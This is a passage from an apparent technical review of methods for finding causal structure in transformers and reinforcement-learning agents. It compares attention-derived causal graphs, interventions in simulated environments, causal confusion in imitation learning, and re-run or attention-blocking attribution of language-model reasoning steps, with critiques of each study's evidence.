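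The match between attention and a causal model is also weaker evidence than it may seem. When a mask blocks later positions, every attention matrix with a positive diagonal equals $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ for some $G$, so even an untrained network with random weights would yield a causal model. The assumption that outputs identify inputs is not enough to tie this model to the data. If every position attended only to itself, each output could identify its input perfectly, yet $AA^{\top}$ would be the identity matrix and the graph would have no arrows, whatever process had generated the data. Training on masked words discourages this pattern but doesn't force the weights to equal total effects.

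Finally, the tests need a sample size, but there is only one sequence. The derivation uses the coordinates of the value vectors as samples. If the third row of the example were (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the partial correlation of steps one and three would be 0.14. This correlation is significant at the 1% level with 512 samples but not with 64, so the same attention map could give either graph.

### Explaining reviews and film recommendations

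Rohekar and colleagues tested whether their graphs help explain a network's predictions. Their algorithm, CLEANN, uses the graph to propose small sets of inputs that might be responsible for a prediction. It removes each set, reruns the network, and stops when the prediction changes. They compared CLEANN with two baselines. Pure-Attention builds a set by hill climbing on the attention weights. Smart-Attention adds an input only if this narrows the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up.

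The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative with BERT. The table shows the average number of word tokens in the explaining set, with 25,000 reviews for each length.

| Method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-Attention | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |
| Smart-Attention | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
| CLEANN | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |

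CLEANN's sets were significantly smaller at every length. For one negative review, all three methods chose "bad". The baselines also chose "pizza" or "cinema", while CLEANN also chose "but", the word that turns the review from praise for the pizza to criticism.

The second task used BERT4Rec, a network that recommends the next film from a user's history. CLEANN found a smaller set of films than Pure-Attention in about 25% of histories and a larger one in about 10%. The new top recommendation was more often one that had already ranked near the top when CLEANN's set was removed than when Pure-Attention's was. This suggests CLEANN's set affected the original recommendation without changing the other recommendations much.

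CLEANN re-runs the network, so its explaining sets are based on real interventions. But these sets may be smaller than the baselines' because of the search, not the graph. CLEANN tries sets in order of size, starting with single inputs, whereas the baselines build up one set. Trying many small sets would tend to produce small explanations even with a poor graph. Running the same search on graphs with shuffled arrows would show how much the graph contributes.

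The re-runs also don't test individual arrows. Removing "bad" and "but" together shows that the prediction depends on the pair, not that either word has a direct arrow to it, and the experiments don't test arrows between words. For recommendations, CLEANN adds the recommended film to the history and takes the attention map from a second run, not from the run that produced the prediction.

### Othello and chess moves as nodes

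Board games are closer to an agent's episodes, because each item in the sequence is a move. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024), the same group applied the method to two GPT models that other researchers had trained to predict the next move, one on about 132,000 real games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million games of chess. Neither model was given the rules or a picture of the board.

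The study's first example, from the game Othello, shows what a correct graph would look like. A player places a disc so that it traps the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Black's first move flips a disc, and Black's second move is legal only because of that flip. White's first move doesn't depend on Black's, but White's second depends on both opening moves. The graph computed from the attention weights has arrows for these dependencies and no others.

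A comparison with the rules over many games would have been a strong test, since a program can work out which earlier moves a later move needs. The main experiments instead measure how clear-cut the graphs are. Rohekar and colleagues build a separate graph for each head in the last layer and collect the p-values from its independence tests. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one found if the two moves were really independent. The confidence score is

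$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}}$$

where $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values of at least 0.01, which count as independence, and $H_{\text{dep}}$ is the entropy of the smaller ones. The reasoning is that p-values for independent pairs should be spread evenly, while those for dependent pairs should cluster near zero.

The test games consisted of random legal moves, unlike the training games. There were 1,000 each for Othello and chess, and 10,000 for the shorter chess sequences. The Othello model's predicted next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. In both games, the models' predictions were legal more often when the confidence score, averaged over heads, was higher.

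Rohekar and colleagues also compared the average scores before legal and illegal predictions at fixed sequence lengths. The difference was significant at lengths from 15 to 22 moves with the full set of independence tests, but only at length 20 with the pairwise correlations alone. Holding other moves fixed therefore added some information about the model's accuracy.

However, an unusual position might both make the attention pattern less clear and make an illegal prediction more likely, even if the model doesn't use the graph. The confidence score is also flawed. P-values spread evenly because of sampling noise, but the method calculates its covariance matrix exactly from the weights. In the first three-step example, the partial correlation is exactly zero, so its p-value is 1. If the attention matrix matched a sparse graph perfectly, the p-values for the missing arrows in these tests would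 all be 1, which would minimize their entropy and lower the confidence score.

Rohekar and colleagues also intervened on the network. They scored all eight heads on each of 1,000 sequences, then skipped some of them when predicting the next move. Accuracy stayed higher when they skipped the lowest-scoring heads than when they skipped the highest-scoring ones, so the high-scoring heads evidently mattered more to the predictions. Those heads may simply have had more focused attention, though, and a comparison with heads ranked by focus would have tested this. Skipping a whole head also can't show whether any arrow in its graph is right.

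### A graph of the model, the data or the game

The theorem is about the process that generated the data, but the board-game study uses several such processes. In its test games, a move depends on earlier ones only because they change what is legal. The models learned from games played by people trying to win, so their attention may also reflect strategy. In the study's chess example, the rules explain one arrow, which stands for a move that made another possible, but not a second, which stands for a move that led the opponent to reply in a certain way.

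The method builds a separate graph for each attention head, so it produces eight graphs for an Othello game that has only one set of dependencies between moves. The study describes these graphs as an ensemble of causal models, and the 2023 paper likewise describes the heads as a mixture of models. Neither provides a way to decide which arrow is right when the heads disagree. Both also use only the last layer, so an arrow from one step may reflect information that an earlier layer copied from another step.

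Rohekar and colleagues match the output at each position with the next move, which the network hasn't received yet, so the attention weights for that output are the same whichever move comes next. If one legal move depends on an earlier flip and another doesn't, both would still have the same incoming arrows in the graph.

The board-game study divides each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry before calculating the covariance. This puts different attention matrices on a common scale but leaves all correlations and partial correlations unchanged, so it doesn't solve any of these problems.

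The study reports neither of two simple experiments that would test the arrows. One could replace the earlier move with another legal one and see whether the later move is still legal, which would test an arrow as a claim about the game. One could also make the same replacement in the model's input and see whether its prediction changes, which would test the arrow as a claim about the model.

### A driving agent

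Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, applied $AA^{\top}$ to a reinforcement-learning agent that drives on a simulated three-lane highway. The nodes in their graphs are the agent's own car and up to six neighbouring vehicles, rather than steps. They pooled the attention weights from the ten seconds before each type of lane change and built the graphs from one of the agent's two heads.

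Before left lane changes, the graphs linked the agent's car to the cars ahead and behind in the left lane. Before right lane changes, the main link was to the car ahead in the right lane. These links are plausible, but Wan and colleagues also found spurious ones between other vehicles. They then built graphs over three moments, five seconds apart, which again linked the agent's car to the cars in the target lane.

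The theorem doesn't cover this use because it requires a row of attention weights for every node, and this agent computes only one row at each moment, for its own car. Pooling rows over time can show which cars tend to receive attention together, but that is a different quantity from the covariance in the theorem. The agent's action isn't a node either, so a link between a neighbouring car and the agent's car doesn't show that the neighbour caused the lane change. Wan and colleagues could have tested this by moving or removing the neighbouring car in the simulator, but they report no such test.

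### Attention tested against known graphs

Simulated data with a known causal graph allow a more direct test. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026), transformers learned to predict the next values of several variables. Raw attention revealed little of the true graph in four-layer networks but was much more accurate in one-layer networks. Gradient-based scores recovered the graph well in deep networks too. When Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation, the resulting changes in the predictions were highly correlated with the gradient scores.

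*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) used sequences of 64 events drawn from 1,000 types. An arrow counted as real if randomising the earlier event changed the probability of the later one by more than a set amount. Attention from a BERT model reached an F1 score of about 50%, where F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found. Conditional independence tests on another network's output probabilities reached 91%. Part of the gap may come from the different networks, but two other methods that used the second type of network, a gradient method and a simple comparison of probabilities, reached only 67% and 69%.

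Both studies are evidence against inferring causal arrows from raw attention weights, as we would expect from the arithmetic. Neither tested ABCD, which is designed to correct the raw weights. Running ABCD on the same simulated sequences would show how much the correction helps.

A network may also hold a causal model outside its attention weights. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer on text about linear causal models, and it learned to answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. They then decoded the causal model from the vectors that the residual connections pass between layers. When they altered those vectors to represent a different causal model, the network's answers changed in predictable ways. This is evidence that the network used the decoded model. Such evidence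 is still missing for the arrows computed from attention.

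## Causal models learned by disturbing the agent

Butkus and Kriegeskorte altered their network's causal model and the network's answers changed, which is evidence that it used the model. Researchers can similarly disturb an agent while it acts in its environment, record what happens, and build a causal model from the results.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, give a small example of what disturbing an agent adds to recording its behavior. Two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it but acts at random 10% of the time. Any recording fits "blue leads" and "red leads" equally well, so watching longer leaves the probability that blue leads at 0.5. The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue leads rose to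 0.82. If blue stepped left too, it fell to 0.36. Repeating the intervention would soon settle the question.

Recordings of an undisturbed agent are sometimes enough to answer a question about an intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* explains that, if the causal graph is already known, a set of rules called the do-calculus determines whether such data can answer a given question. Usually, though, the investigator is trying to find the graph.

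Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to identify all the causal relations among $N$ variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments are enough. Randomising one variable at a time can take $N-1$. For 128 variables, that is 8 experiments instead of 127. The result assumes that there are no hidden variables or feedback loops, and each experiment may need thousands of episodes if the agent is noisy.

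### A floor, a key and a door

Déletang and colleagues applied the approach to trained agents in grid worlds, using a simulator that could rewind an episode, change something and continue. In one test, agents had to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. One agent had trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the pill's side, and a second had trained on every combination of floor and side. In ordinary episodes, both went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters placed the pill independently of the floor, the second agent's rate didn't change, but the first agent's fell to 53.6% because it had been following the floor.

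In another test, the reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and the agent could pick up a key. One agent took the key in 99.8% of episodes with a closed door and about half of those with an open one. In its recorded episodes, it succeeded 97.4% of the time with the key and 98.9% without it, so the key looked useless. But when the experimenters decided whether the agent got the key, it succeeded 97.9% of the time with it and 49.7% without. The recorded success rates were misleading because the door was almost always open when the agent skipped the key. Looking only at episodes with a closed door wouldn't have helped much, since the agent skipped the key in so few of them.

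They also estimated the effect of the door's state on the reward through the agent's decision to take the key. This effect was 0.23, although closing the door barely changed the agent's actual success rate. The two figures are consistent. If the door is closed but the agent treats the key as it does when the door is open, it should fail about half the time. If the door is open, skipping the key does no harm. The estimate of 0.23 is roughly the average of these two cases.

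Such tests take a lot of human work. An analyst has to suspect that the floor matters before testing it, and Déletang and colleagues saw no clear way to automate this. They also reported no confidence intervals.

### Causal confusion

An agent can also learn to depend on its own past actions when the task doesn't require it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem in networks that learn by copying an expert's actions. In one example, a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A network drives better when its images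 leave out the dashboard.

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator treats something that accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. To produce it deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the agent's observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. The imitators predicted the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly with or without this addition. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

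De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). Yet it drove only about half as far and had an average of 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

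A confused agent's policy uses the previous action to choose the next one, even though that action is irrelevant under the rules of the task to what the agent should do now. The previous action can affect the outcome, but only through the agent's response to it. A large attention weight on the previous step could therefore describe the agent accurately but be misleading about the task. A correct causal graph of the environment would describe the task accurately but omit the dependence that explains the agent's mistakes.

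De Haan and colleagues also checked whether independence tests on the recordings could have identified the true causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the expert acts on the car's position and velocity. Position shared 0.38 bits of information with the action and velocity shared 0.71, but the irrelevant previous action shared 0.65. A test has to hold the previous state and action fixed, because they influence everything that follows. Doing so reduced all three figures to below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes too. Position and velocity follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information once those are known. This breaks the faithfulness assumption, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

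They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then intervened by running it with different subsets and recording the returns. The 30 numbers that encode a Pong screen have more than a billion subsets, so they fitted a linear model that estimated each input's separate contribution to the return. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes. The linear model could go wrong where two inputs help only in combination. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) later chose which inputs to hide by changing only the starting state, without using rewards or querying the expert further.

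The problem persists in later work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that see past observations and learn to repeat their last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases in robots and concludes that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. It also cites a paper that rejects the causal diagnosis and blames covariate shift, in which the agent's own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings. The two explanations are compatible, since De Haan and colleagues treat causal confusion as one effect of such a shift. Their imitators did worse when the only change was adding the previous action to their input.

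### A small model that responds like the full system

De Haan and colleagues looked for the inputs a policy ought to use. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead started from a finished policy and looked for what makes its episodes succeed or fail. Their method has three stages:

1. For each time step, draw a small random shift from a normal distribution and add it to the action the policy chooses.
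2. Run 100 episodes with the same sequence of shifts, then repeat this for 100,000 different sequences.
3. Learn a model with just two variables, a cause $Z$ and the total reward $Y$, related by $Y = \alpha Z + W$, where $W$ is noise.

The model comes with two maps. The first, $\tau$, calculates $Z$ from the states and actions of an episode. The second, $\omega$, converts a whole sequence of shifts $i$ into a single shift of $Z$. The maps should satisfy interventional consistency:

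$$\tau_{\#}\big[P_{\text{full}}^{(i)}\big] = P_{\text{small}}^{(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every } i$$

The left side is the distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ after disturbing the real agent and summarising its episodes, and the right side is their distribution after disturbing the small model directly. In practice, training matches the means and variances of the two sides as closely as possible, and a further penalty keeps $Z$ close to a normal distribution.

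A two-step agent shows how the maps work. Suppose its second action partly undoes its first:

$$a_1 = u_1 + i_1, \qquad a_2 = -2a_1 + u_2 + i_2, \qquad Y = 3a_1 + a_2 + u_0$$

where the $u$ terms are independent, normally distributed noise. Take $Z = 3a_1 + a_2$. Substituting the equations gives $Z = u_1 + u_2 + i_1 + i_2$, so $\omega(i) = i_1 + i_2$ and the small model is exactly consistent. The map $\tau$ gives the first action three times the weight of the second, but $\omega$ weights their shifts equally. The weights in $\tau$ are direct effects, with the other action held fixed, while those in $\omega$ are total effects, which include the agent's own correction. The two maps therefore rank the same steps differently.

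Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exactly consistent pair of maps exists, it is unique apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$. The proof requires that:

- noise enters each state and action by addition, and is independent of the noise in the rewards
- the noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as with normal noise
- $Z$ really affects $Y$, so $\alpha$ is not zero
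- consistency holds for every possible shift of every state and action.

Two rival versions of $Z$ would need the same average under every shift, so their difference would always average to zero. Averaging under a shift amounts to convolving with the noise density, so if that density's Fourier transform is never zero, the difference must itself be zero.

The experiments with trained agents didn't meet the last condition, because Kekić and colleagues shifted only actions and could try only a finite number of shifts. They conjecture that when the shifts leave part of the range untested, infinitely many versions of $Z$ minimise their main training objective. The theorem therefore supports the approach in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a map learned from a particular agent is the only one that fits. The method found the exact solution for ten artificial models built to have one, using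 ten million disturbances for each.

### Which parts of an episode mattered

For the trained agents, Kekić and colleagues kept the maps readable by making each one a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each time step. Readers can see when a given angle or force raises the predicted reward. But the maps can't represent a movement that helps only if a particular earlier movement came first.

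In the first task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Episodes lasted 200 steps. The researchers disturbed the first 75 and measured the reward over the rest. One policy did better when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. Because the task is symmetrical, this difference was a bias in the policy, and the average rewards for the two starting regions confirmed it. The simulator chose the starting position at random, so the comparison is as good as an experiment in which the researchers set the position themselves.

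A second policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then drove it through a full turn. The $\omega$ map indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end. That must mean the end of the first 75 steps, since no later steps were disturbed. Further analysis of the episodes supported this diagnosis.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm driven by artificial muscles played table tennis. The robot tended to earn high rewards when it swung the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. It also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern. The evidence about the ball comes from variation in the incoming shots, because shifting the robot's actions can't affect the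 ball before contact.

Kekić and colleagues also ran an earlier, linear version of their method, from *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), which doesn't need a causal graph in advance either. In table tennis, its largest weights fell just before and during contact with the ball, when one would expect success to be decided. The linear maps couldn't show which positions were good or bad at those moments, and for the first pendulum policy they missed the difference between clockwise and counterclockwise swings.

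The weights after contact need more caution. Episodes normally ended between steps 90 and 100 if the robot hit the ball and between steps 125 and 135 if it missed, and the researchers filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. The presence or absence of zeros at step 110 therefore distinguishes hits from misses. A map could predict the reward from this padding without identifying a cause.

The method also assumes that a given time step means much the same thing in every episode. This assumption is reasonable when each episode begins with an incoming ball, but it would rarely hold for a language-model agent.

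Another obstacle is that each dataset needed 10 million episodes, which took about 150 processor core-hours per pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. For the pendulum, explaining a policy trained on 1 million steps took 2 billion steps of simulation. If the question concerns only one episode, re-running that episode with one step changed takes far less computation. The small model is more useful for finding patterns of behavior that recur across episodes.

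### Intervening in a fitted model

Wang and colleagues, whose braking and Blackjack examples came up earlier, disturb a causal model fitted to recordings, so they don't need to run new episodes. To score a state variable, they shift its value at the current or an earlier step by a small amount $\delta$ and divide the resulting change in the action by $\delta$.

The paper compares its score with saliency, which changes one input to the policy and leaves the others alone. Saliency applied to the policy itself is also an intervention, although the paper calls it associational. It measures the direct effect of an input on the action, while the paper's score measures the total effect, including routes through other variables.

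The farm example shows the difference in numbers. The policy decides how much to irrigate from radiation $D$, humidity $H$ and crop weight $C$:

$$I = \frac{(D^2 - 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2)}{0.6}$$

With $D = 0.70$, $H = 0.12$ and $C = 0.44$, this gives 0.67. Raising humidity alone by 0.1 lowers irrigation by 0.060, so humidity has a saliency score of 0.60. Rain is not an input to the policy, so it has no saliency score. In the environment, however, each unit of rain raises humidity by 0.7, so rain has a causal score of about 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42.

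Humidity also affects irrigation indirectly, by changing how much the crop grows. Wang and colleagues report a higher causal score than saliency score for humidity and attribute the difference to this indirect effect. Their published equations imply that the effect is weak. If growth depends on the previous day's irrigation, the indirect effect changes the causal score by only a few percent for plausible amounts of water, and it lowers the score if the crop has had too little. Any larger difference would have to come from errors in the small neural network they fitted to the recordings.

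In the braking example, saliency gives the distance travelled a score of zero. The causal score is higher, but only because of the arrow the investigators supplied. In Blackjack, the causal method can score the player's previous total, which saliency can't. The previous total usually scores the same as the current one, since an extra point carries forward. The scores occasionally differ, when an extra point would have changed the previous decision to draw or stop.

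In the lunar lander task, the two methods largely agree. They differ only for the lander's position and angle, which also affect the action by changing whether its legs touch the ground. The causal scores suggest three phases. Angle, rotation and sideways speed matter most during the initial fall, vertical speed gains importance while the lander brakes, and sideways position and speed stand out at touchdown. The scores measure how sensitive the policy's decisions are to these variables, so they don't show how much each phase contributes to a safe landing.

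### Disturbances that lead somewhere unfamiliar

A disturbance has to be large enough to have a visible effect, but a large one may put the agent in a situation it never met in training. The result then partly measures how badly the agent copes with unfamiliar situations. Kekić and colleagues chose shifts just large enough that the average reward started to fall. In their artificial models, the correct maps were harder to recover when the shifts were smaller relative to the noise.

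The size of the shift, $\delta$, also affects the scores of Wang and colleagues. In the braking example, distance has a nonzero score only around steps 303 to 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking. A larger $\delta$ widens this window because it can push the car past the switching point from further away. So a score of zero earlier doesn't mean that the policy ignores distance then. In a fitted model, a large shift also reaches states that the recordings never covered, where the equations' predictions are little better than guesses.

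Some tests examine how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a room where the reward was always in the southern quarter, then moved the reward elsewhere. The agent collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. These results are useful evidence about where the agent will fail, but they don't show what caused its successes in the south.

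Their memory test shows how to avoid the problem. An agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and must turn left or right at the end. One agent had no internal memory but turned correctly at least 97% of the time in ordinary episodes, because it walked along the wall on the side the cue indicated. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, it turned correctly only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other. An agent with internal memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time.

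After the push, the first agent was wrong almost every time, which is strong evidence that it was using the wall as its record of the cue. If the push had merely confused it, it would probably have been right about half the time. The opposite wall was also familiar to the agent from episodes with the other cue, so this result is clearer than the drop in returns on the ice in Suau and colleagues' T-Maze.

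## Attention, causal graphs and re-runs compared on the same steps

Most of the studies so far applied one kind of measure to each agent, so they can't show how often attention, causal graphs and re-runs pick out the same steps. A few applied two or more measures to the same steps. The most detailed comparison is in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), where each step is one sentence of a language model's reasoning.

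### Twenty reasoning traces

The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, R1. R1 had learned by reinforcement learning, but the smaller model had not. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that the smaller model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences.

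They measured how much each sentence affects later ones in three ways:

- They let the model continue 100 times after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The effect on a later sentence is the difference in how often a sentence with that meaning turns up.
- They looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and averaged the attention that each sentence gets from sentences well after it.
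- They blocked all attention to the sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the later tokens changed. The text stayed the same.

The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman) within a response, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and re-runs | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
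| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocked attention and re-runs, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocked attention and re-runs, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention and re-runs agree weakly but consistently, with a positive correlation in 18 of the 20 responses. This agreement is about a sentence's average effect on what the model writes later, not its effect on the final answer.

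Blocking attention to a sentence approximately measures its direct effect on a later one, because the sentences in between keep their original wording. In a re-run, the model rewrites everything that follows, so re-runs measure the total effect. The two measurements should agree best when few sentences lie in between, which fits their higher correlation for nearby sentences.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. In sentence 13, it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. In the re-runs, this suggestion greatly raised the chance of success. The sentence seemed useless when the experimenters instead stopped the model right after it and demanded an answer, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. Blocking attention revealed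 other links, such as one from the model's decision to check its first answer to its later explanation of why that answer was wrong.

Across all the responses, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt tended to get a lot of attention from receiver heads, and changing them affected the final answer relatively strongly. Sentences that checked earlier work also got a lot of attention, but changing them affected the answer less. A high attention score therefore doesn't show whether a check changed the result or confirmed it.

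Bogdan and colleagues also disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads with the most concentrated attention (receiver heads), and to 37% when they disabled other heads in the same layers. Receiver heads evidently matter more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter more than other sentences.

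A sentence's position affects its attention score too. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, but it is also closer to the sentences that might attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this confounder and correct for it only by ignoring each sentence's nearest neighbours.

### Whether the correlations are low or only noisy

If two scores have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.22 means the scores rank a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time, and a correlation of 0.34 means they do so about 62% of the time. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues still consider the correlations between blocked attention and re-runs substantial, because the two methods measure partly different kinds of effect and re-runs are noisy.

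A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much agreement noise could hide:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations of each measure with a fresh repeat of itself. Attention weights on a fixed text hardly change when recalculated, so their repeat correlation is close to 1. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.22, the repeat correlation of the re-runs would have to be as low as 0.22², or about 0.05.

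Zhang's two sets of re-runs were much more consistent than that, with a repeat correlation of 0.33 over all steps and a median of 0.60 within the episodes that allowed the calculation. If the re-runs of reasoning were equally noisy, the true correlation with attention would be about 0.38 using the 0.33 figure, or 0.28 using the 0.60 figure. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 re-runs to Zhang's 16 and averaged over many later sentences, so their results were probably less noisy. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it suggests that most of the disagreement is real.

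Methods designed to predict the effect of a change can do much better. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers edited a language model's internal vectors at several positions and estimated each edit's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They undid ten selected edits in each sequence, one at a time, and recalculated the output. The median rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another. Ranking the edits by size gave 0.36 and 0.53. The measured effects are probably less noisy than those from re-runs, since the model doesn't write new text each time.

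In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer that drives a simulated car and learned by imitating a rule-based driver. In more than 80,000 scenes, they removed each surrounding object in turn and recalculated the car's plan, without using random re-runs. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the planned path by an average of more than 1.5 metres. Just listing the objects in a different order caused changes this large about 1% of the time.

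They ranked the objects by attention in the last layer, by total attention over all layers and by attention rollout. None of these rankings found every relevant object, and settings that found more of them also flagged more irrelevant ones. Last-layer attention did worst at every setting. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but less well at intersections and on multi-lane roads.

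Some of the apparent errors may come from the removal test. If two stopped cars block the same lane, removing either one leaves the other in the way, so both may count as irrelevant even though the agent's car is braking because of them. Attention to either would then count as an error. Removing pairs of objects would show how often this happens. Because the thresholds are high, an object with a modest effect also counts as irrelevant.

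### Removing what an agent attends to in its memory

*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with an agent's performance on whole tasks. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter language model, prompted but not trained for the tasks. Before each task, it retrieved a written record of a similar earlier episode. The steps in this comparison are therefore those of the retrieved episode, not the agent's own steps in the current one.

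Hong and colleagues used a set of labelled examples to find the attention heads that attended most strongly to the relevant part of the memory. They then scored each step of a retrieved record by the most attention it received from these heads at any point in the new task. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of steps clearly reduced performance, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% had little effect. Disabling the heads eliminated most of the benefit of the memory, but disabling random heads made little difference.

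This is good evidence that carefully chosen heads can separate useful memories from useless ones, but weaker evidence about individual steps, because the comparison covers only the two extremes. A step's score is also the sum of the attention to all its words apart from the recorded observation, so longer steps tend to score higher. Removing the top 20% may therefore have removed more text. Removing random steps of the same length would be a better comparison.

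In one failed household task, the agent had to heat a mug in a microwave. At the decisive moment, it attended strongly to a remembered step that contained the right kind of action but also misleading wording about opening the door, and it opened the microwave instead of heating the mug. After Hong and colleagues' program corrected the wording, the agent attended to the same step again and heated the mug. The attention pattern was similar whether the memory caused a mistake or helped, so it showed which memory the agent was using but not the effect of using it.

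The program uses attention to decide which parts of a memory to rewrite. In ALFWorld, which Zhang also used, the agent's score rose from 70.9 with the original records to 81.3 with the rewritten ones. A version that edited the records without attention reached 77.6, but it also left out a second call to a powerful language model, so the difference may not come from attention alone.

### A causal model of one piece of reasoning

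AttriCoT, a method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced, fits a structural causal model to a single response. It divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences. For each unit $t$ that the model wrote, it predicts the average log-probability of the unit's tokens from the earlier units that are present:

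$$S_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{i<t} \beta_{it}\, I_i + u_t$$

$I_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is in the text and 0 if the experimenter has removed it, and $u_t$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_{it}$ is the strength of the arrow from unit $i$ to unit $t$. AttriCoT estimates it by removing one unit at a time and running the model on the remaining text. Each pass measures the effect on every later unit, so the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of units.

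In this default version, the causal model adds no information beyond the removals. Suppose a sentence has an average log-probability of −0.2 in the full text and −1.4 without unit 3. A regression with no penalty on large coefficients fits both numbers exactly with a coefficient of 1.2, the difference between them. The linear form matters only for predicting the effect of several removals together. It assumes that the effects add up, which fails if two sentences state the same fact and either is enough.

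Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by ranking the earlier units for each sentence, removing up to the top-ranked 20%, and measuring how far the sentence's log-probability fell. They compared it with the attention blocking from *Thought Anchors*, with asking language models to rank the units, and with a method that needs less compute and sets attention weights to zero in only one layer. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for a set of school maths problems (higher is better). For every method except AttriCoT, it shows the best version tested.

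| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Blocking attention in all layers | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
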